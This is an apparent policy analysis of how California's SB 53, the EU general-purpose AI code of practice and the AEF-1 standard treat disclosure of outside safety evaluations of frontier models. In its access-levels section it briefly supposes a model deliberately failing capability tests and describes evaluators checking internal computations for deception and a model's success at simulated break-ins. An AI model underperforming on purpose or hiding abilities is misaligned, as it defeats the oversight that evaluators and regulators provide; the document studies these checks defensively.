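The act also does not require any outside testing. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but it could answer that it rarely uses them. If it used none for a particular model, it could comply by reporting that.

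The neighbouring items give readers some protection against selective publication. They require a developer to summarise all the assessments done under its framework, along with their results. If it commissions three outside tests under the framework and likes only one result, it cannot lawfully publish that one alone. But the developer writes the framework, so it has a lot of influence over which tests fall under it.

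No agency has the power to clarify this provision. The act directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not to the contents of the report. Unless the Legislature amends the provision, its meaning will depend on what the Attorney General decides to enforce and how a court responds.

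### Redactions, misleading statements and penalties

Developers may redact the documents they publish under the act when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are sensible, and the descriptions they require resemble the redaction statements that some evaluators publish.

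The redaction rules affect outside testing less than they first appear to. The developer only has to provide a summary, and it can leave a fact out of a summary without redacting anything. If it never writes down that the evaluator had four days, it has no redaction to explain. The rules also apply only to the developer's own documents, so a contract that lets a developer block or edit an evaluator's report remains as lawful as it was before.

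The ban on misleading statements may matter more. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Suppose a developer states in its system card that independent experts found no dangerous abilities, but omits that they had only three days and could only query the model by typing prompts. The Attorney General could argue that the omission makes the statement misleading. The developer would reply that the statement was literally true and that other companies write their cards the same way, and it might well win. The case would be much stronger against a developer that had received an alarming report, blocked its publication,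 and then cited a reassuring one.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold for counting as large. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for other frontier developers that break the ban on misleading statements.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a developer's contract with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, required secrecy about the work, the developer could argue that it need not disclose CAISI's involvement.

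### What the July 2025 bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a tougher bill a year earlier, SB 1047, which would have made developers hire outside auditors to check their compliance. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, which reported in June 2025. Wiener then built many of the group's recommendations into SB 53.

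The version of 8 July 2025 did cover the conditions of outside tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out its contents in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. If an outside organisation under contract had assessed a model's risks under the developer's safety protocol, the developer would have had to publish the results, together with:

- "the time and extent of predeployment access" that the organisation received
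- whether the organisation was independent
- the nature of any constraints the developer had placed on the assessment
- the nature of any constraints on what the organisation could tell the public or government officials.

The July bill would also have barred a developer from using a contract, such as a non-disclosure agreement, to stop an organisation that helped it assess catastrophic risk from going to the Attorney General or a federal authority. This protection would have applied if the organisation had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed such a risk or that the developer had broken the transparency rules.

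The draft clause was good but had gaps. It didn't require disclosure of the evaluator's name, the amount of any payment or the model snapshot tested. The word "time" could mean dates or a number of days. The clause applied only to organisations that contracted with the developer, so it might have left out some government and academic testers.

The committee kept the access clause and added annual independent audits starting in 2030, which gave the small auditing industry about four years to grow. Auditors would have checked whether each developer was following its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine that. The developer would have had to give auditors all the information they needed and send the Attorney General a short summary within 30 days after each audit was complete. The committee approved the bill 9 to 0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California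 Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

### What legislators removed, and why

Bloomberg Government reported in *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry by late August. Legislators amended the bill on 2 and 5 September. By the second date, they had replaced the access clause with the line about the "extent" of evaluators' involvement.

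In a second analysis titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". It listed the removal of the 2030 audits among these changes. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception for misleading statements, and moved assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential summaries. The committee did not mention the access clause by name, but the clause presumably falls under "simplifying disclosure requirements", the only recorded reason that fits.

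The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee stated that outside red-teamers and auditors therefore have no protection under the act. I think this cut harms outside testing more than any other except the removal of the access clause, because evaluators are the most likely to know when a developer has exaggerated the testing they did.

The opponents' published letters contain no specific objection to disclosing an evaluator's access or independence. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis, reproduces a letter from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The group complained that detailed transparency reports could help competitors and show attackers where a model was weak, and that even describing a redaction could reveal sensitive information. These concerns are about the content of safety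 tests and barely apply to disclosing that an evaluator had ten days to run them. Opponents may have raised the access clause in private negotiations, but if so, they left no public explanation.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, said that SB 53 had returned to the committee because it was substantially amended on the Assembly floor, and she limited testimony to two witnesses a side, with two minutes each (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The Senate gave the bill final approval two days later, by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

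### Whether a bare name would be enough

A system card that reads "METR evaluated this model" probably falls short of the enacted wording because it doesn't describe the extent of the evaluator's involvement. Adding a sentence on what METR tested would probably be enough. The developer could even leave out METR's name, since "an outside organisation tested the model for biological risks" describes the extent of involvement about as well.

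The table compares how the July draft and the enacted law treat the facts that readers need. The last column gives examples of developers and evaluators that have disclosed each fact anyway.

| Fact about the outside test | July 2025 draft | Enacted law | Example of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's name | Not required | Not required | Anthropic named Apollo in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card |
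| Dates or length of access | Required, as the "time" of access | Not expressly required | Anthropic gave AISI's time with Claude Opus 4.6 as three working days |
| Depth of access | Required, as the "extent" of access | Not expressly required | METR listed its access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including raw reasoning |
| Payment | Only whether the evaluator was independent | Not required | Google DeepMind has disclosed that it pays outside testers for their time |
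| Limits on the assessment | Required | Not expressly required | OpenAI disclosed that ARC could not train GPT-4 further |
| Publication terms | Required | Not required | METR explained OpenAI's rights over its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report |

Some system cards from 2026 disclosed more than the law required. The Claude Opus 4.6 card disclosed that AISI had only short access and that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. The developer could have met the legal minimum by stating only that two outside organisations had examined the model for signs of misalignment. The GPT-5.5 card included how long SecureBio had for its testing, although a sentence on what SecureBio tested would probably have been enough.

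Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predates the law, has half a page on unnamed testers. If a developer published something similar today and described what the testers had examined, the Attorney General would have trouble showing a violation. Under the July draft, the same half page would clearly have been inadequate if the testers were under contract.

SB 53 makes it harder for developers to hide whether outside testing took place, but it does little to help readers tell a strong test from a weak one. The most useful facts in recent system cards are still voluntary disclosures by developers.

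### Is disclosure enough without verification?

The working group endorsed the principle of "trust but verify", and the July committee argued that the bill needed verification. The committee wrote that the public should not expect complete honesty from developers, just as a teacher would not expect it from students grading their own exams. The working group had also pointed out that developers can disclose only what they know. Outside evaluators bring more people and a wider range of backgrounds, so they may find risks that an honest developer would have missed.

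The enacted law does not require verification of developers' statements. A developer keeps its unredacted documents but has no general duty to send them to the state. If it writes that outsiders tested its model "extensively" when they had four days, the Attorney General would need some reason to investigate. The most likely source of that information is the evaluator, who may have signed a non-disclosure agreement and has no whistleblower protection under the act. The act does protect employees who work on these risks, but that helps only if someone inside the company objects.

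People who commented on the working group's draft pointed out that the auditing field was immature and lacked standards, and that auditors had trouble getting access to models. Under those conditions, a mandatory audit could become a formality. The committee responded by delaying the requirement until 2030 and treating it as a way to create a market for competent auditors. I find this fairly convincing, although four years is a long time in AI.

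Restoring the audits would not have told the public much about outside tests. The audit summaries would have been exempt from public records law, and the Attorney General would have published only anonymised, aggregated information from them. The auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol, not how long METR had access to a particular model. For readers of system cards, losing the access clause mattered more than losing the audits, and keeping it would have cost much less.

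### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic supported the final version of SB 53. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that the law would stop competition from pushing companies to disclose less. Newsom had made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that rules for a technology still in its infancy had to be adaptable.

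Outside testing ranges from short government tests to reviews of a company's methods, and one set of questions will not suit every form. A list fixed in 2025 could also go out of date. The July draft, for example, did not mention token budgets. A word like "extent" can be read to cover such details as practice improves, and the act encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

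The trade groups also said that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Their concern is reasonable when so many details are mandatory, though the act already ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation.

Flexibility is a good reason not to dictate how evaluators should test a model or for how long. The July draft of SB 53 dictated neither, though the European Union's code of practice does give a guideline for time. Under the draft, a developer could have given an evaluator two days and forbidden it to publish, as long as the developer disclosed both facts to the public. It could have answered each of the four questions in a sentence, whatever form the testing took. The argument for flexibility therefore supports much of SB 53's general approach, but not the decision to drop the access clause.

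A better compromise would have kept the four questions and let developers answer "not applicable" if they gave a reason. This would have accommodated unusual arrangements while still requiring developers to disclose ordinary ones.

### New York, a California audit bill and the White House accord

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first stricter than SB 53 in some ways. In mid-2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two and noted that the New York bill required independent audits, gave developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the bill had no equivalent of California's transparency report for each deployed model, where a developer would disclose an evaluator's access.

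New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that moved it closer to SB 53. The agreement cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The California committee had cited an earlier version of the bill, so the audit duty it described may not have survived.

California legislators have since returned to auditing. A 2026 bill analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would create a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The bill defines an AI auditor broadly enough to include companies, non-profits and academic institutions. It also provides for published standards that identify AI systems whose safety substantially exceeds the minimum. This addresses one of the main objections to the 2030 audits, that auditors had no agreed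 standards to work from.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is a pledge, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose legal duties. OpenAI has carried out the pledge through agreements with four outside assessors. Its value depends on what such agreements contain and how much of them the public can see.

California's SB 53 can make a developer's pledge legally enforceable, because it penalises a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own published framework. If a company promised in its framework to publish every evaluator's access dates and publication terms, it could be penalised up to $1 million for each violation of that promise. It could remove the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. Developers that say they support openness about outside testing could therefore bind themselves to it now, without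 waiting for the Legislature to restore the clause it dropped.

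## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union asks developers for far more detail about outside tests than California does, but nearly all of it goes to a regulator, and the public is entitled to very little. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, covers when a developer needs an outside evaluator, what that evaluator must receive, and what the developer must report about the arrangement.

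### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. When the code came out, this category covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. That is a tenth of California's threshold. The companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET's list of these duties does not mention outside evaluators, and the requirement to use them comes from the code.

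Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act, with less paperwork than other methods require. CSET calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", which slightly overstates it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts who led the drafting, states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

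The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so many of the 21 will never need it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. The act still binds non-signatories that offer the most advanced models in the EU, but they could argue that tests by their own staff are enough.

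The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers instead. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or recalled, according to the European Commission. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

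The office still calls dialogue its "first tool of choice", but it has begun to use its new powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Critics complain that enforcement is slow and short of resources (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

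Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, but the main delays apply to rules other than those for general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that legislators postponed requirements for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule, and the Commission's page on the code mentions no revision of the 2025 text.

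### When a developer needs an outside evaluator

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. It must also look for other risks. Unless an exemption applies, qualified and independent outside evaluators must test the model for each risk, in addition to the developer's own staff.

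During development, signatories need only run lighter tests and need not involve outsiders. The code therefore has the same gap as SB 53 for models used internally.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already on the market. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions, which a developer must check separately for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
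- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially.

This exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, but the code does not require the reference model to have had an outside test. Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can be the reference, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It also appears that an exempt model can become the reference for the next one, once it has been through the rest of the process and the AI Office has its report. Developers must allow a safety margin for measurement error, but the code does not expressly prevent minor gains from adding up across successive models.

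A developer is also exempt if it searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for example with a public call that stayed open for 20 business days, and it must treat the missing test as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some exemption is necessary while there are so few evaluators, but the wording covers any failure to appoint one. If a developer insisted on a veto over publication and every evaluator refused, it could try to claim the exemption. It might even argue that those evaluators were unqualified, because an evaluator that needs commercially confidential information must agree to protect it. The AI Office could reject such a claim, since the developer has to justify the exemption in its report.

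### What the evaluator must receive

Signatories must give outside evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Information can include the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), relevant training data and earlier test results. Signatories must also provide enough computing power for evaluators to repeat their tests, and engineering help to find bugs that might make the model look weaker than it is. They may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

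The guideline on time is that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods. This is worded as an example, so a developer can offer less if it can defend the choice. Charnock and colleagues overstate it when they at one point call it a requirement. All the disclosed access windows in the earlier table for releases after August 2025 were shorter. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the code, because other evaluators may have had longer, but the AI Office has an obvious reason to ask whether they did.

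The chapter is much weaker on publication. It defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through management, and that is free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions". An evaluator could have that freedom and still have no right to publish its conclusions.

Evaluators who test a model after its release have better protection. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules on security and user data. They also may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publication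 would materially increase the risk. This limit on delays would also be a good rule for tests before release, when a developer has more to gain from withholding findings.

### What industry objected to

Earlier drafts of the code were more demanding. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to the expectation that evaluators be given sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It argued that these expectations "go far beyond the still-evolving norms" of giving selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It called for the code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

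The paper was right about existing practice, but a code that only recorded what companies already did would not have improved anything.

The final text makes some of the changes industry wanted. It drops the word "non-restrictive" and now describes access as "adequate", with deeper forms "as appropriate" and subject to security measures. It omits a proposed commitment to spend a set percentage of engineering hours, which the paper also opposed. Reviews of how well a company follows its own safety framework are due every 12 months, rather than every six months, which the paper had objected to. The text now lists bug bounties and support for outside research as example methods for monitoring a model after release.

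The final text keeps most of what matters to evaluators, including time, computing power and engineering support, and access after release is free of charge. The drafters issued a third draft between the second and the final text, so this comparison can't show when they made each change.

### What the regulator receives and what the public sees

Signatories describe their risk assessment to the AI Office in a Model Report. The table compares what the code (Samwald et al.) requires the report to contain about outside evaluators with what the developer must publish.

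| Fact about the outside test | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an outside evaluator took part | Yes, with a justification if none did | Not expressly required |
| Why the developer chose this evaluator | Yes, by reference to the qualification criteria | Not required |
| Access, time and other resources | Yes, from the developer or directly from the evaluator | Not required |
| The evaluator's own report | Yes, if available and confidentiality allows | Only if someone chooses to publish it |
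| Effect on the decision to release | Yes | Not required |
| Test results | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each test | A high-level description, in some cases |
| Payment and publication terms | Not expressly required | Not required |

This is far better than what readers of system cards can count on. A developer must send the office all the results that help explain the risk, not only the favourable ones. Having evaluators describe their access directly is also valuable because it removes the developer's chance to exaggerate, but the developer decides whether they do so.

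Developers must give the office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The interim version must explain whether outside evaluators influenced the release decision, but it need not include their reports or describe their access. The office might not learn until 15 business days after release that evaluators had, for example, only three days with the model.

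The developer must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. A model that counts as similarly safe needs no published summary. CSET criticised these limits for greatly reducing public scrutiny, and the criticism is fair for outside tests. The summary only has to describe results and safeguards, so the developer can even leave out the access dates and the evaluator's name.

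Sending details to a regulator is still useful because the AI Office can compare what different companies gave their evaluators and act on what it learns. It can also commission its own independent evaluations, including with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But a reader who sees a favorable result in a system card cannot consult the Model Report, and the law requires the office to protect confidential information.

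Evaluators who believe a developer has misdescribed their work may have another way to report the problem. The AI Office has a confidential reporting tool for people "working with" developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That phrase seems broad enough to include outside evaluators, whom California left out of its whistleblower protections.

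### Turning "appropriate access" into levels

The code leaves open what "appropriate" access means. Its glossary allows for best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues matched these three standards to three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
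|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, written reasoning, earlier saved versions, a helpful-only version, and safety filters that testers can switch off | Adds training on the tester's own data, control over how the model selects words, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds all internal computations, training towards a goal the tester defines, and direct access to the filters |
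| Information | Topics in and missing from the training data, system prompt, tools, assertions about internal tests, and the design and performance of safeguards | Adds detailed methods of internal tests and non-public settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
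| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network by itself. The results below are invented to show how the levels differ.

At AL1, the team has 20 business days. It switches off the safety filters on the helpful-only version of the model and has it attempt 40 simulated break-ins, of which 4 succeed. The team reads the model's reasoning in the 36 failures to tell real inability from refusals and software faults, then fixes and reruns the faulty tasks. The developer asserts that its own tests found nothing that contradicts the results. The team reports a success rate of 10%, but it can't tell whether a little more training would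 raise that figure or whether the model failed some tasks on purpose.

At AL3, the team has more time and can test more thoroughly. It trains a copy of the model on examples of successful attacks, and the copy succeeds in 14 of the 40 tasks, or 35%. The team also examines the internal computations during the failed attempts for patterns associated with deception, reads the developer's transcripts, and checks the breakdown of the training data for material that resembles the test. It can then report what a determined attacker might get from the model if they could retrain it, along with some evidence on whether the model was hiding its abilities.

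Access to word probabilities, which begins at AL2, helps teams assess rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a team that samples 500 answers has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 500). With the probabilities, the team can calculate how likely that answer is without having to sample it.

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the code, partly because of its rules on testing after release. They argue that if a developer must then give outsiders the model's reasoning and a version with few safeguards, it can hardly claim that the same access is too risky a few weeks earlier. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers. They found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access.

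The code's text supports a higher minimum for a major new model. Outside evaluators must meet the same technical standards as internal teams, including the use of at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities. One example the code gives is further training, which is possible only at AL2 or above. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation, and the AI Office's interpretation will matter more than theirs. They also acknowledge that they worked from public information, which may not reflect the access companies give in private.

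### Keeping deeper access secure

Deeper access also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators might leak ways around safeguards, misuse a helpful-only model or carry knowledge from one developer to a competitor. They think leaks are unlikely and that ordinary precautions from other industries would reduce most of these risks.

RUSI examined the same problem from the perspective of security specialists. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google, whose own models outsiders test, supported the project. The authors identify seven categories of risk:

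- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. They rate even typed queries as high risk for bypassing safeguards. Permission to read the model's internals is rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change them is rated high for tampering and several other risks, and is the most dangerous overall. The ratings are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative. Most of their real-world examples do not involve safety evaluators. The closest example is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, after which the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network.

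The distinction between reading and changing a model's internals is a useful addition to the access levels. Further training changes a model, but if the evaluator trains an isolated copy, as Hurel and colleagues recommend, the version the public will use stays the same. A developer could therefore allow training at AL2 with much less risk than the rating for write access suggests.

Their other proposals include secure computing environments from which nobody can export the model, logins that expire automatically, vetting of evaluators' staff, and contracts that require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data. The developer would run most of the technical controls and share most of the rest with the evaluator.

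Some of these controls could weaken an evaluator's independence. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review evaluators' query patterns and that sessions be logged and reviewed. Under the code, developers would need the evaluator's permission to store or analyse the test questions and answers. The two sides could agree to log who connected, when, and how much data left the system, without recording the questions. If a developer insists on seeing more, the evaluator should disclose this access as a condition of the test.

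Hurel and colleagues take the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but define them differently. They place access to the model's raw reasoning and system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. A developer that announced "AL1 access" could therefore mean that testers could see the model's raw reasoning or that they could not. Until everyone uses the same definitions, developers and evaluators should list what the testers could use and treat the level as shorthand.

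### Who counts as qualified and independent

The code's definition of independence leaves many cases unclear, such as whether an evaluator that earns a tenth of its income from one developer is financially dependent on it. The AI Office is trying to settle such questions with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. This system is separate from the standard that evaluators wrote for themselves.

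The office presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The experts generally welcomed the proposal but raised some concerns, asked for clarifications, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The office says its current views are open to change.

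The office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some will probably be scored under the system they helped shape. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and the office makes the final decision, but it is a reason to publish the criteria in full. The office has so far spoken of communicating "(parts of)" the system.

How strict the scores are will also affect the exemption for developers that cannot find an evaluator. If very few organisations qualify, developers will find it easier to show that they searched and failed, and more models will reach the market without an outside test. If almost anyone qualifies, developers can choose evaluators that depend on them for money. The office could reduce this problem by accepting a less independent evaluator when no better one is available, provided the developer publishes its connection to that evaluator.

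## AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators published their own standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), on 4 December 2025, seven months before the AI Office held its workshop on independence. The 19-page standard includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish alongside their findings. Adoption is voluntary and developers have no duties under it, so it works only if evaluators insist on its terms or readers learn to discount reports that ignore it.

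### Who wrote it

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, produced AEF-1. (The similarly named Frontier Model Forum represents developers.) Transluce founded and chairs the network, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the standard, which METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes as covering the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. They also worked on a companion standard, STREAM, which covers what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM so far deals with chemical and biological weapons.

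Evaluators have a good reason to write such rules together. If one demands control over its own report, a developer can hire another that doesn't. A shared minimum makes this harder. But the members also have an interest in writing rules they can already meet, and the three early adopters the network cites (METR, Transluce and SecureBio) all helped produce the standard.

### Conditions to meet and facts to disclose

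AEF-1 covers five subjects: sufficient access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. Some provisions require a condition to be met, while others only require the evaluator to disclose whether it was met.

Section 2.2 of the standard reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company under test, and an evaluator under its control fails this condition even if it discloses that control. Section 2.4 requires only disclosure: the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". An evaluator partly owned by a rival company can therefore comply with section 2.4 by disclosing the ownership. The checklist question about staff who currently work for the developer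 or a direct competitor falls under the same section.

This is a reasonable way to divide the rules in a field where few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked for a developer. A ban on every tie would leave very few evaluators. But disclosure leaves readers to decide how much each tie matters, and they can judge only the ties that the checklist reveals.

SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published its own practices under the standard's five headings. The table shows which practices SecureBio treats as fixed rules and which it treats as matters to disclose.

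| Subject | Fixed rule at SecureBio | Matter for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Request versions without safety filters or safety training; test snapshots as close as possible to the released configuration | Which configurations it had; whether access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | No funding that depends on results; no developer control over the work | Whether it received funding; other relevant conflicts |
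| Control over analysis | SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the interpretation and write-up | None listed |
| Methods and results | None listed | Tests, tools and settings used; results; access window, and the likely effect of any shortfall on the judgement of risk |
| Sensitive information | Developers may not remove results to hide performance or unfavourable findings | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |

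The access row contains the weakest of the fixed rules. SecureBio can promise to ask for a version without safeguards, but only the developer can supply it. If the developer refuses, SecureBio's practice is to report that access was insufficient, so the apparent condition becomes a disclosure. SecureBio also judges for itself whether access was sufficient. Publishing the configurations and the window alongside that judgement is valuable because readers can then disagree with it.

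SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It discloses in every public report which arrangement applied. The rule against funding that depends on results addresses the most obvious problem, extra payment for favorable findings, but evaluators still have an incentive to win the next contract.

The redaction rule is much stronger. A developer sees the draft and may point out confidential business information, but it has no authority to remove a finding because the finding looks bad. METR had only an informal understanding to this effect for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. However, a reader can't tell from SecureBio's published principles whether each developer has signed a contract giving up the right to object. It can also be hard to separate confidential information from an embarrassing finding. For instance, a finding that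 a safeguard fails against a particular kind of question might reveal how the safeguard works. In such a case, the reader has to rely mainly on SecureBio's statement about whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

SecureBio's list of what it reports is detailed, but it omits the purpose of the measurement and the statistical uncertainty in the results. Both are in the minimum that ISED, the Canadian department, proposes. Uncertainty matters a lot when a test has few questions or the evaluator had time to run it only once.

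### The promises applied to GPT-5.5

SecureBio published its own report on GPT-5.5, separately from OpenAI, as it had promised. Independent publication is one of the practices it added to AEF-1 so that others would not take its findings out of context.

The promise on insufficient access is harder to keep with the eight days of access that OpenAI's system card reported. SecureBio has a stock of existing biology tests, so eight days may have been enough to run them and compare the scores with those of earlier models. Building a new test for an ability that GPT-5.5 had and earlier models lacked would be much harder in that time. Under its principles, SecureBio should state any such gap in its account of the model and explain how it affects the judgement of risk. Reporting only the number of days does not do this, because a reader who isn't a biologist can't know which tests take a week and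 which take a month.

The promise of independent publication is limited, because SecureBio publishes a report or a shorter statement "for results where public disclosure is appropriate" and decides which results qualify. Some discretion is unavoidable for work on biological weapons, but SecureBio could always disclose that an assessment took place, and when.

### What evaluators must keep private

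Evaluators who promise transparency also have to keep some of their own information secret. SecureBio's practices illustrate the evaluator's side of the mutual privacy that Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call for.

SecureBio keeps a "holdout set" of tasks that it shares with nobody. It regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on its other tasks. If a model does much better on the other tasks, its developer may have trained it on them, deliberately or by accident.

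The comparison is less reliable when the holdout set is small. Suppose a model answers 70% of the shared tasks correctly but only 50% of the holdout tasks, and the two sets are equally hard. With 100 tasks in each set, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about once in 200 comparisons, so the evaluator would have strong evidence of a leak. With 20 tasks in each set, it would appear by chance about once in four comparisons. An evaluator with a small holdout set could easily miss a leak or accuse a developer unfairly.

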